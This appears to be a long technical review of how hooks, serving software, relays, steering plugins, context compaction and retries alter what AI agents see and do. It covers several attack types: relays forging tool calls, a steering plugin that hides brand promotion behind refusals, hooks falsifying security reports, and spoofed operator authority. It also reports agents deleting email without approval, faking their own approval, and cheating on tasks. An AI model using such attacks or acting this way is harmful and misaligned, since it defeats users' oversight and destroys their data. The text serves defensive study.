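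Administrators of both Codex and Claude Code can restrict the harness to centrally managed hooks, so that individual users no longer decide which hooks run. This also blocks any useful hooks that employees or plugins would otherwise add. Claude Code still runs hooks from plugins that the administrator has made compulsory, so somebody has to check the updates to those plugins.

### Limits on what a hook can reach

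Least privilege is an old security principle that each program should have only the access its job requires. A hook that formats code needs to write to the project's files, but it doesn't need access keys or a network connection. Without them, a malicious hook could not send the keys to a stranger's server, even if the user had approved the hook.

Li and colleagues recommend this remedy but did not test it separately, though their results suggest it would help. Averaged over the seven harnesses, attacks that hijacked computing power and attacks that loosened the harness's permissions each succeeded in more than 93% of runs. Attacks that put the machine under remote control succeeded in only 41.7%, and attacks that installed something to last beyond the session succeeded in 55.3%. Neither of the last two types ever succeeded on Codex. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates to restrictions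 on the network and the file system.

In the Hermes harness, one type of hook runs inside the agent's gateway process with all of that process's access, including its loaded credentials. The hook isn't sandboxed, and Hermes doesn't ask the user to approve it before it first runs. *Event Hooks*, Nous Research's documentation for the feature, defends this design by arguing that anyone who can put a file in the hooks folder could already run code as the user. That is reasonable for hooks that users read and then install by hand, but it would not justify giving the same access to a hook that arrives in an automatic update.

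Restrictions on file and network access do not stop the hook that falsified the security report, because the hook needs only the tool's output, which the harness passes to it. For such hooks, Li and colleagues propose that the harness keep the original output and record every change. A user who doubted the model's verdict could then compare the original report with the altered one. The model could also compare them, but only if the harness put the original in its context.

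## Serving software and relays that change what the model said

The hook that falsified a security report changed what the model read. Other software, such as the serving software that runs the model, can change what the model writes before the harness receives it. Many agents also reach the provider through a relay, a separate service that passes messages in both directions and can alter them.

### From the weights to a reply

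A model's weights are a file of numbers, which the serving software uses to produce a reply. The software first puts the conversation into a prompt template, a fixed layout with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If the server uses a different layout from the one used in training, the model receives text unlike the text it was trained on.

Numerical code then calculates a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i* in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

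*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The operator chooses the temperature, *T*. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable. The software samples each new token from the resulting probabilities.

Some services also constrain the format of the output. If the reply has to be a valid tool call, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a model would refuse a certain request in plain words 99% of the time. If the format leaves no room for a refusal, the software rules out those replies and produces a tool call every time, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

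### Faults at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem only to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August.

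Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each platform needs its own optimised code. McAllister, who wrote the postmortem, says the company has strict standards for keeping the platforms equivalent. Even so, one of the bugs lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to the dates Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*.

A model can sometimes recover from a fault like this because it reads the tokens already chosen before it scores the next one. If a stray character appears in the middle of an explanation, the model can correct it a few words later. It can't do this when the error is in the last part of a tool call, which the harness may run immediately.

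The next episode, in spring 2026, came from changes to Claude Code rather than the serving software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten waiting times. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. One evaluation later showed that prompt changes of this kind lowered performance by 3%. The company had undone all three changes by 20 April.

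Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public one, the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing straight away, although Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report.

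The reasoning bug also shows how a model can help earlier, during code review. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code change and the related repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. In an affected session, even Opus 4.7 could work only with the reasoning that remained.

### A steering plugin with a hidden purpose

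Activation steering changes a model's behaviour as it runs, without retraining it. Each layer of the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A steering plugin adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activation at a chosen layer, for example to make refusals more likely. People share these plugins online, as they do harness extensions.

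Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a plugin that strengthens refusals, as advertised, and also secretly promotes a brand. It changes the activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + α[*g*(*h*)*v*ₐ + (1 − *g*(*h*))*v*ᵣ].

Here *v*ₐ pushes the model towards the brand, *v*ᵣ pushes it towards refusal, and α sets the strength. The gate *g*(*h*) is 1 or 0, depending on whether a simple calculation on *h* exceeds a threshold. The attacker sets the threshold so that shopping questions trigger the advertisement and harmful requests trigger the refusal.

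Yan and colleagues tested the plugin with six brands on five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The plugin raised the share of answers to neutral shopping questions that mentioned the chosen brand from between 4% and 60% to between 62% and 100%. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from mentioning Mercedes in 8.9% of answers to 95.6%. The models also refused 96% to 100% of harmful requests, each at the same rate as with an honest plugin that only strengthened refusals, so a user who tested the advertised function would have found nothing wrong.

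These experiments involved brand mentions in chat, so they don't establish how well a plugin could steer an agent towards a particular harmful action. But they do show that checking the weights is not enough, because the plugin doesn't change the weight file, which still passes any authenticity check. Further alignment training would not be a dependable defence either, because an attacker can compute new vectors for the retrained model.

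The software that loads these plugins offers little protection. Yan and colleagues audited eight steering libraries and found that none verifies a plugin's signature or hash, and that four can run arbitrary code while loading one. Their defence, which checks for abnormal changes to the activations at run time, cut the attack's success rate by 80% in the setting they tried.

### Why a test in one setting does not certify another

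A safety test measures a whole configuration, which includes the weights, the numerical code, the template, the temperature, the system prompt and any steering. A provider that changes one of these is serving a different policy. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the probabilities of complete replies to the same context in the tested configuration and in the one that customers use. Then

|*P*₁(harm) − *P*₂(harm)| ≤ TV(*P*₁, *P*₂),

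where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two configurations give to any set of replies.

The test result carries over only if this distance is small, and tiny differences add up over a long reply. If the next-token probabilities are up to 0.001 apart at every step, the distance for a reply of 1,000 tokens is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63 in the worst case. Most changed tokens do no harm, but a fault can also occur mainly in circumstances the test never covered, such as a session that has been idle for an hour or a question about which car to buy.

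Customers often cannot tell which configuration they are getting. *AgentProv* (2026) presents a method for auditing whether a provider has silently substituted another model, compressed the advertised one or wrapped it in extra software. Audits that rely only on the output text are unreliable, because a system prompt that the provider adds can distort the output so much that an honest provider fails the audit.

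### How a relay comes to read everything

Developers use relays, also called routers, to reach several providers with one key, to save money or to get around regional restrictions. The developer replaces the provider's address in the harness with the relay's. The harness opens a connection to the relay under TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The relay decrypts the message, checks which model it is for and opens a second TLS connection to the provider. The reply comes back through the relay in the same way.

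An eavesdropper on either connection sees only encrypted data, but the relay can read the whole conversation. TLS verifies that the harness is talking to the relay the developer chose and that nobody altered the data between the two, but it doesn't verify what the relay does. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer whose traffic passes through a reseller, an aggregator and a large routing service before it reaches the model's host. The developer chose only the reseller, but all three can read and change the messages.

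A relay of this kind is an example of the outside code *g* that changes a model's action. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks by such relays. In the crudest, the relay discards the model's reply and sends the harness a malicious tool call instead. The harness receives the same call whatever the model wrote, so no policy can prevent it from arriving. The model may not find out afterwards, because the harness sends the conversation back through the relay with the next request, and the relay can restore the original tool call in the copy the model reads.

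### Malicious relays on the open market

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They sent a coding agent's traffic through each relay and, as Crosley explains, ran every returned tool call in a sandbox that recorded its effects. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen relays used Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

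Two of the relays hid their attacks from testers. One did not attack during the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. The sample may contain more than nine malicious relays, because the researchers would have missed any whose conditions for attacking were never met. However, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out services for large companies, so the 2% rate does not apply to relays in general.

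The researchers also set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators began routing customers' traffic through them. This exposed 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so a single altered command would probably have been enough to do damage.

### What tampering achieves

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, measured the effects of a relay that changes one field of a tool call, then has the same model reword the surrounding explanation so that the change doesn't stand out. In one test, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a widely used framework for websites. The relay altered one line of the patch so that Django no longer made untrusted input safe before displaying it. All the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

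Across 60 runs on Django bugs, the tampered code failed a hidden security check 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% for honest runs. The patches passed the public tests in only 51.7% of the tampered runs, so at most that share could have passed the tests while containing a security flaw. On a larger set of programming exercises, the tampering worked on 72.6% of all tasks and in 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests.

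Luo and colleagues found similar results outside coding. On a benchmark covering ten kinds of agent, the relay redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks on average, with rates of 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 99.4% for MiniMax-M2.5. A model cannot affect a single forged call, but over several turns it can refuse to continue after reading an odd result, which may explain some of this difference.

To test the safeguards built into coding agents, Fu and colleagues inserted 400 malicious tool calls into each of three coding tasks in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents blocked none of them. Claude Code's planning mode failed because it only instructs the model not to change anything, and the forged calls did not come from the model. Automatic review failed because the requests to the reviewing model went through the same relay. The researchers did not test Claude Code's default mode,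 in which a person approves actions, so the result applies mainly to agents that work unattended.

They then added two safeguards to Claude Code. The first, a list of permitted web domains and software packages, stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. For the second, they had models review the calls, contacting these models directly instead of through the relay. This stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, but about half of the calls that the least accurate reviewer blocked were harmless. Crosley reports that a list similar to the first safeguard blocked every attack in Liu and colleagues' laboratory tests. Those attacks all relied on an unlisted domain or package, and an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time.

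All these safeguards judge whether a command looks dangerous. One altered line in a patch looks like ordinary programming, so a more reliable defence would check whether the command is the one the model wrote.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Some teams avoid outside operators by running a relay on their own servers, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fu and colleagues report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Crosley traces the attack to a publishing token stolen through an earlier compromise of the security scanner Trivy.

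Luo and colleagues distinguish this incident from response tampering because the malicious code was in the package itself, so the attackers did not need to rewrite any replies. The incident is therefore evidence that attackers target relay software, but not that they used LiteLLM to change what agents did. They could have done so, because whoever controls the relay's code can change any message that passes through it.

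Teams that run their own relay also depend on its ordinary security. In August 2026 LiteLLM's developers disclosed a separate flaw that let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to an address the user chose. They had already released a fix.

### Responses signed by the provider

A digital signature lets the holder of a private key mark a message so that anyone with the matching public key can detect a change. Email services already sign messages in this way, because mail passes through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. Luo and colleagues designed a version for agents called sign-c. It adds a gateway in front of the model and a small checking program beside the harness, and it handles each reply as follows:

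1. The gateway extracts the parts of the reply that the harness will act on, which are the tool calls and the reason the reply ended. It puts them into a standard form, κ(*c*), so that harmless reformatting by the relay makes no difference.
2. It computes hashes of κ(*c*) and of the request *q*, and combines them with the session *s* and the turn *t* into a record *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩.
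3. It signs *b* with its private key and sends the signature with the reply.
4. The relay passes the reply on. It can still read the fields it needs for routing.
5. The checking program computes *b* again from the request it sent and the reply it received. It lets the harness act only if the two records match and the signature is valid.

A relay could delete the signature, so the checking program must be configured in advance to always require one from this provider. It must also obtain the public key by a route the relay does not control. If these conditions hold and the private key stays secret, a successful check proves that the gateway signed exactly these tool calls in answer to this request.

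The process added about 3 milliseconds to model responses that took a median of 17.8 seconds. It rejected every tampered reply and none of the 694 unaltered ones, although the tests did not cover relays that convert between providers' formats or reassemble streamed replies. The signature does not cover the model's prose, so a relay could still alter the report the user reads. Keeping secrets from the relay requires a further layer of encryption, which sign-c offers as an option.

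The main obstacle is that the provider has to take part. Crosley writes that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls.

### Relays in attested hardware

A relay can also offer guarantees without the provider's help by running in an enclave, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or modify. The hardware hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs a statement containing this hash, which is called a measurement. This process, called attestation, lets a remote user check which program is running.

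Xie, Wu and colleagues built a relay of this kind, AEGIS, in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). Only the 851 lines of code that handle readable messages run in the enclave. Billing, user accounts and the rest stay outside. Before using the relay, the client reads this code or has a coding agent read it, builds it, and confirms that the measurement matches the one the operator published in a public log.

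At the start of each session, a program on the client's machine sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns a hardware-signed statement containing this number, the measurement and a hash of the connection's certificate. The client sends its request only if all three are correct. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged. The operator can see the messages' size and timing and can cut the connection, but cannot read or alter the contents.

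The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 2 came from the enclave and the client's checks. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds. AEGIS blocked all four types of attack that Xie and colleagues tried, including conditional attacks like those the two relays hid from testers.

This guarantee relies on trusting more than the 851 lines of code. Users must also trust the processor's maker, the client's checking program and the authorities that issue web certificates. Someone also has to notice any flaw in the code. When Xie and colleagues planted ten violations, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. They exclude physical attacks on the processor and leaks through its internal timing from the guarantee. They also warn that an operator who records message sizes and timing may be able to reconstruct part of a streamed reply, even though it is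 encrypted.

| Problem | Signed responses | Attested relay |
|---|---|---|
| The relay alters a tool call | Detected before the harness acts | Prevented |
| The relay alters the model's prose | Not covered by the signature | Prevented |
| The relay copies secrets | Prevented only with the extra encryption | Prevented |
| The provider's software produces a faulty reply | Not detected | Not detected |

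The last row applies to any fault that occurs before the gateway signs the reply or the enclave receives it. If a numerical bug corrupts a file name or a steering plugin changes a recommendation, the gateway still signs the result and the enclave delivers it unchanged. Neither remedy covers the user's machine, where a malicious hook can still falsify a tool's output.

Some services extend attestation to the software that serves the model, so a client can check what is running before sending a prompt. This could reveal an undeclared steering plugin if the measurement covers the plugin. It probably would not have revealed Anthropic's 2025 bugs, because attestation identifies the software without showing that it is correct, and Anthropic had deployed the faulty software itself.

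## How the harness decides what the model sees

A signed reply or an attested relay can prove that a message arrived intact, but neither covers what the harness put in the message. On a long task, the harness has to leave some text out. If it leaves out a rule the user gave, the model works without that rule.

### How compaction loses a rule

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe context compaction in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness:

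1. After each reply from the model, the harness compares the number of tokens used with a threshold. Most harnesses set this at 90% to 95% of what the model can read at once.
2. Once the total reaches the threshold, the harness asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. The harness starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The old messages no longer reach the model.
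4. When the new context fills up, the process repeats. The model writes the next summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since, so a rule missing from one summary rarely returns in a later one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summaries replacing histories of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens were similar in length, between about 300 and 900 tokens.

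In such a short summary, the model mostly keeps what it needs for the next step. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people and models describe progress as what is done and what remains. A rule about what not to touch, when to stop or whose approval to get isn't progress, so a summary can omit it and still read well. In one of the paper's examples, an agent was repairing a failed service. The summary kept the goal and the fact that an earlier version was available, but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. The agent then restored the earlier version without asking.

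If an agent loses a rule that the user typed into the conversation, it may be unable to recover it, because the rule may exist nowhere else that the agent would look. The agent can recover from most other losses. For example, if it forgets which file it edited, it can look through the project.

A rule can also survive in a damaged form. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a rule to delete files only if a certain check succeeds, which a summary turns into advice to clean up "when appropriate". Or the wording may survive but become attached to the wrong file or account.

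### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started mass-deleting her email. Willison (2026) quotes her account. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. According to Ahmed (2026), she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

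The explanation is plausible, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to Yue herself. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after she sent three new messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held those messages back, or the model may have read them and kept deleting.

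Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of the incident. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and a similar instruction. The agent ran the open model gpt-oss-120b, and its harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. They produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with neutral prompts such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

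Only five of the 20 summaries kept the user's rule. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that continued without the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 that continued with it (8%). These rates are rough because they come from one model and so few summaries, but the difference is large.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on seven models. Each test starts with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. Routine work follows until the history is long, and then the model gets a request to do what the rule forbids. Ordinary software checks whether the model's tool call breaks the rule.

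The main experiment had 1,323 runs, divided equally among seven conditions. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After a single compaction, the models broke a rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When nobody had stated a rule, the models did what it would have forbidden in 47% of runs. So an agent that emails the outside lawyer after compaction is mostly doing what it would do for a user who had no objection.

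Chen also had a separate model judge whether the rule was still present in 405 compacted histories from five of the models. Some of these runs included text planted to encourage the loss of the rule. The violation rate was 0% where the rule remained and 38% where it did not. Three judges from different developers rechecked 81 runs without planted text and got almost the same result, 0% and 40%.

Long contexts can make models less reliable even when nothing is missing, so Chen used GLM-5.1 to test separately whether length explained the failures. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

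The 30% figure comes from a harness set to compress heavily. As Chen tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept in the summary fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction raised violations further, to 78% after four rounds.

Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so their study isolates the effect of losing them but doesn't measure how often compaction removes them. On four kinds of task where violations were common, five models broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them. The rate was 0% when an equally compacted summary kept them, so shortening the history didn't cause violations by itself.

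A missing rule causes harm only if the agent has occasion to break it. In 90 runs with five models, including some where the rule was missing or damaged, Santos-Grueiro recorded no unsafe proposals. Those runs ended with a neutral request, such as to finish the maintenance work, whereas Chen's ended with a request for something the rule forbade. The different requests probably explain much of the difference in results. Chen's 38% is therefore the risk once the agent receives such a request, and the risk in an ordinary session is lower.

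### The model that writes the summary

Chen tested whether the summarising model or the acting model was responsible by having each of three models act on summaries written by all three. The table shows the share of runs in which the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs per pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
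| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed safe in the main experiment because it worked from its own summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. Averaged over the table, the rate of rule-breaking ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model writes the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acts on it.

Violations depend on the acting model as well as the summariser, so Chen goes too far in concluding that they follow only the summariser. When both models worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek. Ying and colleagues also found that when the rules were missing, violation rates ranged from 30% for one acting model to 92% for another.

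An acting model may be unable to distinguish a user whose rule was lost from one who never set it, so always refusing or always complying fails one of them. But the model can often ask, and asking before an irreversible step causes little disruption when someone is there to answer.

Both the harness and the model therefore contribute to this failure. The harness determines when to compact, what to tell the summariser and which text to exempt. But a model writes the summary, so better training could help. In one set of tasks with three rules, Salle and colleagues found that summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, 43% of the summaries by Opus omitted at least one rule.

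Better instructions to the summariser help less than one might expect. OpenCode's prompt already includes an instruction to record "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically to preserve standing rules, but in their hardest setting the summaries still kept fewer than 40% of them.

Some harnesses discard the oldest messages instead of asking a model to summarize them, and training the model can't improve that step. Chen tested a component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that works this way. It removed the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke the rule in all 20 runs. In a separate comparison, a method that kept the first message as well as the latest ones had no violations, because the rule was in the first message.

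### Long tasks with steady scores

Developers could easily miss the problem if they checked only whether the agent finished its work. Salle and colleagues ran agents for hours on tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. With a compaction threshold of 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's context was compacted about 15 times per run, compared with twice at 380,000. Its scores hardly changed, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

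The rules fared worse than the scores. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the user told the agent in the first message not to copy the original program, use the internet or derive its version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The agent could recover its progress from its own files, but the rules were only in that first message.

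Some agents did cheat in these tasks, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate the rules.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already includes summarising in the reinforcement learning of its own model. If the reward in such training depends only on completing the task, the model has little reason to keep a rule in its summary when dropping it doesn't lower the score. A developer who wants summaries to preserve rules would probably have to reward that directly.

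The losses may be smaller in real use. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions of people working with Claude Code and identified 269 instructions that still applied at compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang and colleagues report a much lower average of 17%. They mostly tested smaller open models, usually with a single rule inserted at the start of a long and often unrelated history. Two of their methods, which only select existing text, kept almost nothing. With real constraints from software projects, the best method kept only 28.6%. The overall rate depends on the model and the material. In both studies, though, instructions about how to work were among the first to disappear.

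### Rules in the weights and rules in the context

Five of Chen's nine rules were specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write only in English. The other four were safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules and by 6 points for the safety norms. It did not increase violations of the rules against revealing the number or switching off security logs.

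The harness can't remove what training has put into the weights. But every customer shares the same weights, so the weights can hold only what should apply to nearly all customers. Training can't teach a shared model that nobody may email outsiders, because another company may use the same model to write to its clients. A company could train its own copy, but it would have to retrain it whenever a rule changed. And an instruction like Yue's, which concerned one inbox on one afternoon, has to be in the context.

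Training can still teach habits that make such rules safer, such as asking before a mass deletion or copying standing instructions into a summary. Even trained-in norms are not fully reliable without a reminder. Violations of the rule against destroying data in a live database rose by 14 points after compaction. As Chen notes, safety benchmarks mostly test widely shared norms, which may be why developers have paid little attention to the loss of other norms.

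### Keeping rules outside the summary

The obvious remedy is to pin the rules, which means the harness stores them separately, exempts them from compaction and puts them back word for word afterwards. In Chen's main experiment, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. It didn't make the models overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

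Many harnesses already protect the system message this way. Chen found that rules placed there survived compaction intact. When the same rules were placed elsewhere, compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in a stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output.

The harness has to identify a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any standing instruction to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the setting, but only 88% of the rules restricting the agent's actions, which are often the ones that prevent damage. Chen adds that pinning works only for rules someone has stated explicitly. The list also only grows, so the harness would need a way to delete rules the user has withdrawn. It would also need to pass the current rules to stored tasks that run later.

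Pinned rules also take up space, and they may not all fit. In 25 of 48 overload tests by Santos-Grueiro, simple forms of pinning sent the model an incomplete set of rules without any warning. Checking beforehand that the whole set fits, and stopping if it doesn't, turned those 25 silent failures into halted runs. This check guarantees that the model never runs with an incomplete set of rules, whatever it outputs, provided that the checking code works and the stored list is complete.

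The model may still disobey a rule that the harness guarantees it will read. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's rule right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight emails. The harness carried out every deletion without a separate approval, so the user was protected only if the model obeyed. Pinning looked perfect in Chen's runs, possibly because each run ended in a single tool call, which gave the models fewer chances to break the rule.

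A model can also break a pinned rule when later text falsely claims the operator's authority. In Chen's tests, such text raised violations from 0% to 17%, and adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule only reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that solving this requires a channel for the operator's instructions that is separate from the text the model reads, since anyone who can add to that text can imitate the operator.

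The harness also supplies the labels that show the model who is speaking. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness can present outside text as the user's own words, and that a model that obeys its instruction hierarchy, the ranking of sources it learned in training, will then give that text the user's authority. Teaching the model to follow the ranking more strictly would only give the mislabelled text more weight, so the fix has to be in the code that assigns the labels.

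## Schedulers, retries and restored sessions

Even when a harness keeps every rule in the context and labels every message correctly, the model may still lack a fact it needs that only an outside service has. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer €200, and the harness reports a timeout after 30 seconds without an answer. The agent cannot tell from the timeout whether the request was lost, the charge went through but the confirmation was lost, or the request is still in a queue and about to take effect.

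If only the confirmation was lost, the model can find the charge in the customer's account. But if no charge appears there, the model can't tell from the account whether the request was lost or is delayed and may still go through.

### A delayed payment

The table shows what happens with an agent that checks before it retries, assuming that the list of charges is always up to date. In the last column, both requests have the same idempotency key, a label the service uses to ensure that it carries out the request at most once.

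| Time | First request lost | First request delayed | Delayed, same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Agent requests the charge | Agent requests the charge | Agent requests the charge |
| 12:00:30 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 12:00:35 | Agent looks and finds no charge | Agent looks and finds no charge | Agent looks and finds no charge |
| 12:00:40 | Agent retries, and the service charges €200 | Agent retries, and the service charges €200 | Agent retries, and the service charges €200 |
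| 12:01:30 | Nothing arrives | First request arrives, and the service charges another €200 | First request arrives, and the service recognises the key and charges nothing |
| Total | €200 | €400 | €200 |

When the agent retries, it has seen the same things in every column, so more care at 12:00:35 would not have helped. It could wait longer before retrying, but a long enough delay would still make it fail. Li proved in September 2026 that every policy that only checks and retries has this weakness. The proof applies the general argument about identical observations to a clock.

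Suppose a request has a new effect each time it runs, does not accept an idempotency key, and times out at time *t*₀. It may never run, or it may run at *t*₀ + δ. A new effect takes up to λ to appear in a lookup.

1. Suppose a policy always completes the task in the world where the request never runs, and does so within a time *T* after the timeout.
2. Only a retry can complete the task in that world, so the policy must retry by *t*₀ + *T*.
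3. Let δ be longer than *T* + λ. The delayed request has then had no effect by the time of the retry, so every lookup until then gives the same answer in both worlds.
4. The policy acts only on what it observes, so it also retries in the world where the request is merely late.
5. The late request runs at *t*₀ + δ, and the action has now happened twice.

If an agent always finishes within ten minutes and lookups lag by two minutes, any request that runs more than 12 minutes after the timeout produces a duplicate. The agent can avoid this only by not always finishing, for instance by reporting the payment as uncertain, or by getting more information. If the service guarantees that no request runs later than Δ after the timeout, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, look once and then retry safely. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

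Undoing the payment is no safer than repeating it. An agent that responds to the timeout by issuing a refund, without checking that the charge went through, gives away €200 if it didn't. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists this among eight ways outside effects can go wrong.

### Why a key works

Li's other proposition assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. If a request contains several actions and stops halfway, a repeat must resume where it stopped. Under these conditions, an agent that resends the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation acts exactly once.

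The original request, the retry and any copy that the network makes all carry the same key, so at most one of them takes effect. The agent keeps retrying until the service confirms, so at least one takes effect, and the agent never has to find out what happened to its first request.

This guarantee depends on the service, and it holds only if the first request carried the key, the service eventually responds, and the key is still stored when a late copy arrives. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses a service that commits to storing keys for 24 hours. After that, repeating the key is no longer enough to make a retry safe.

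### What agents did after a fault

Li used a benchmark called LIMBO to measure how often agents duplicate actions. LIMBO simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injects twelve kinds of fault. Ordinary code compares the agent's task with a ledger of everything that took effect. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in a minimal harness and three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex). Every task asked the agent to perform each action exactly once.

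| Fault | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

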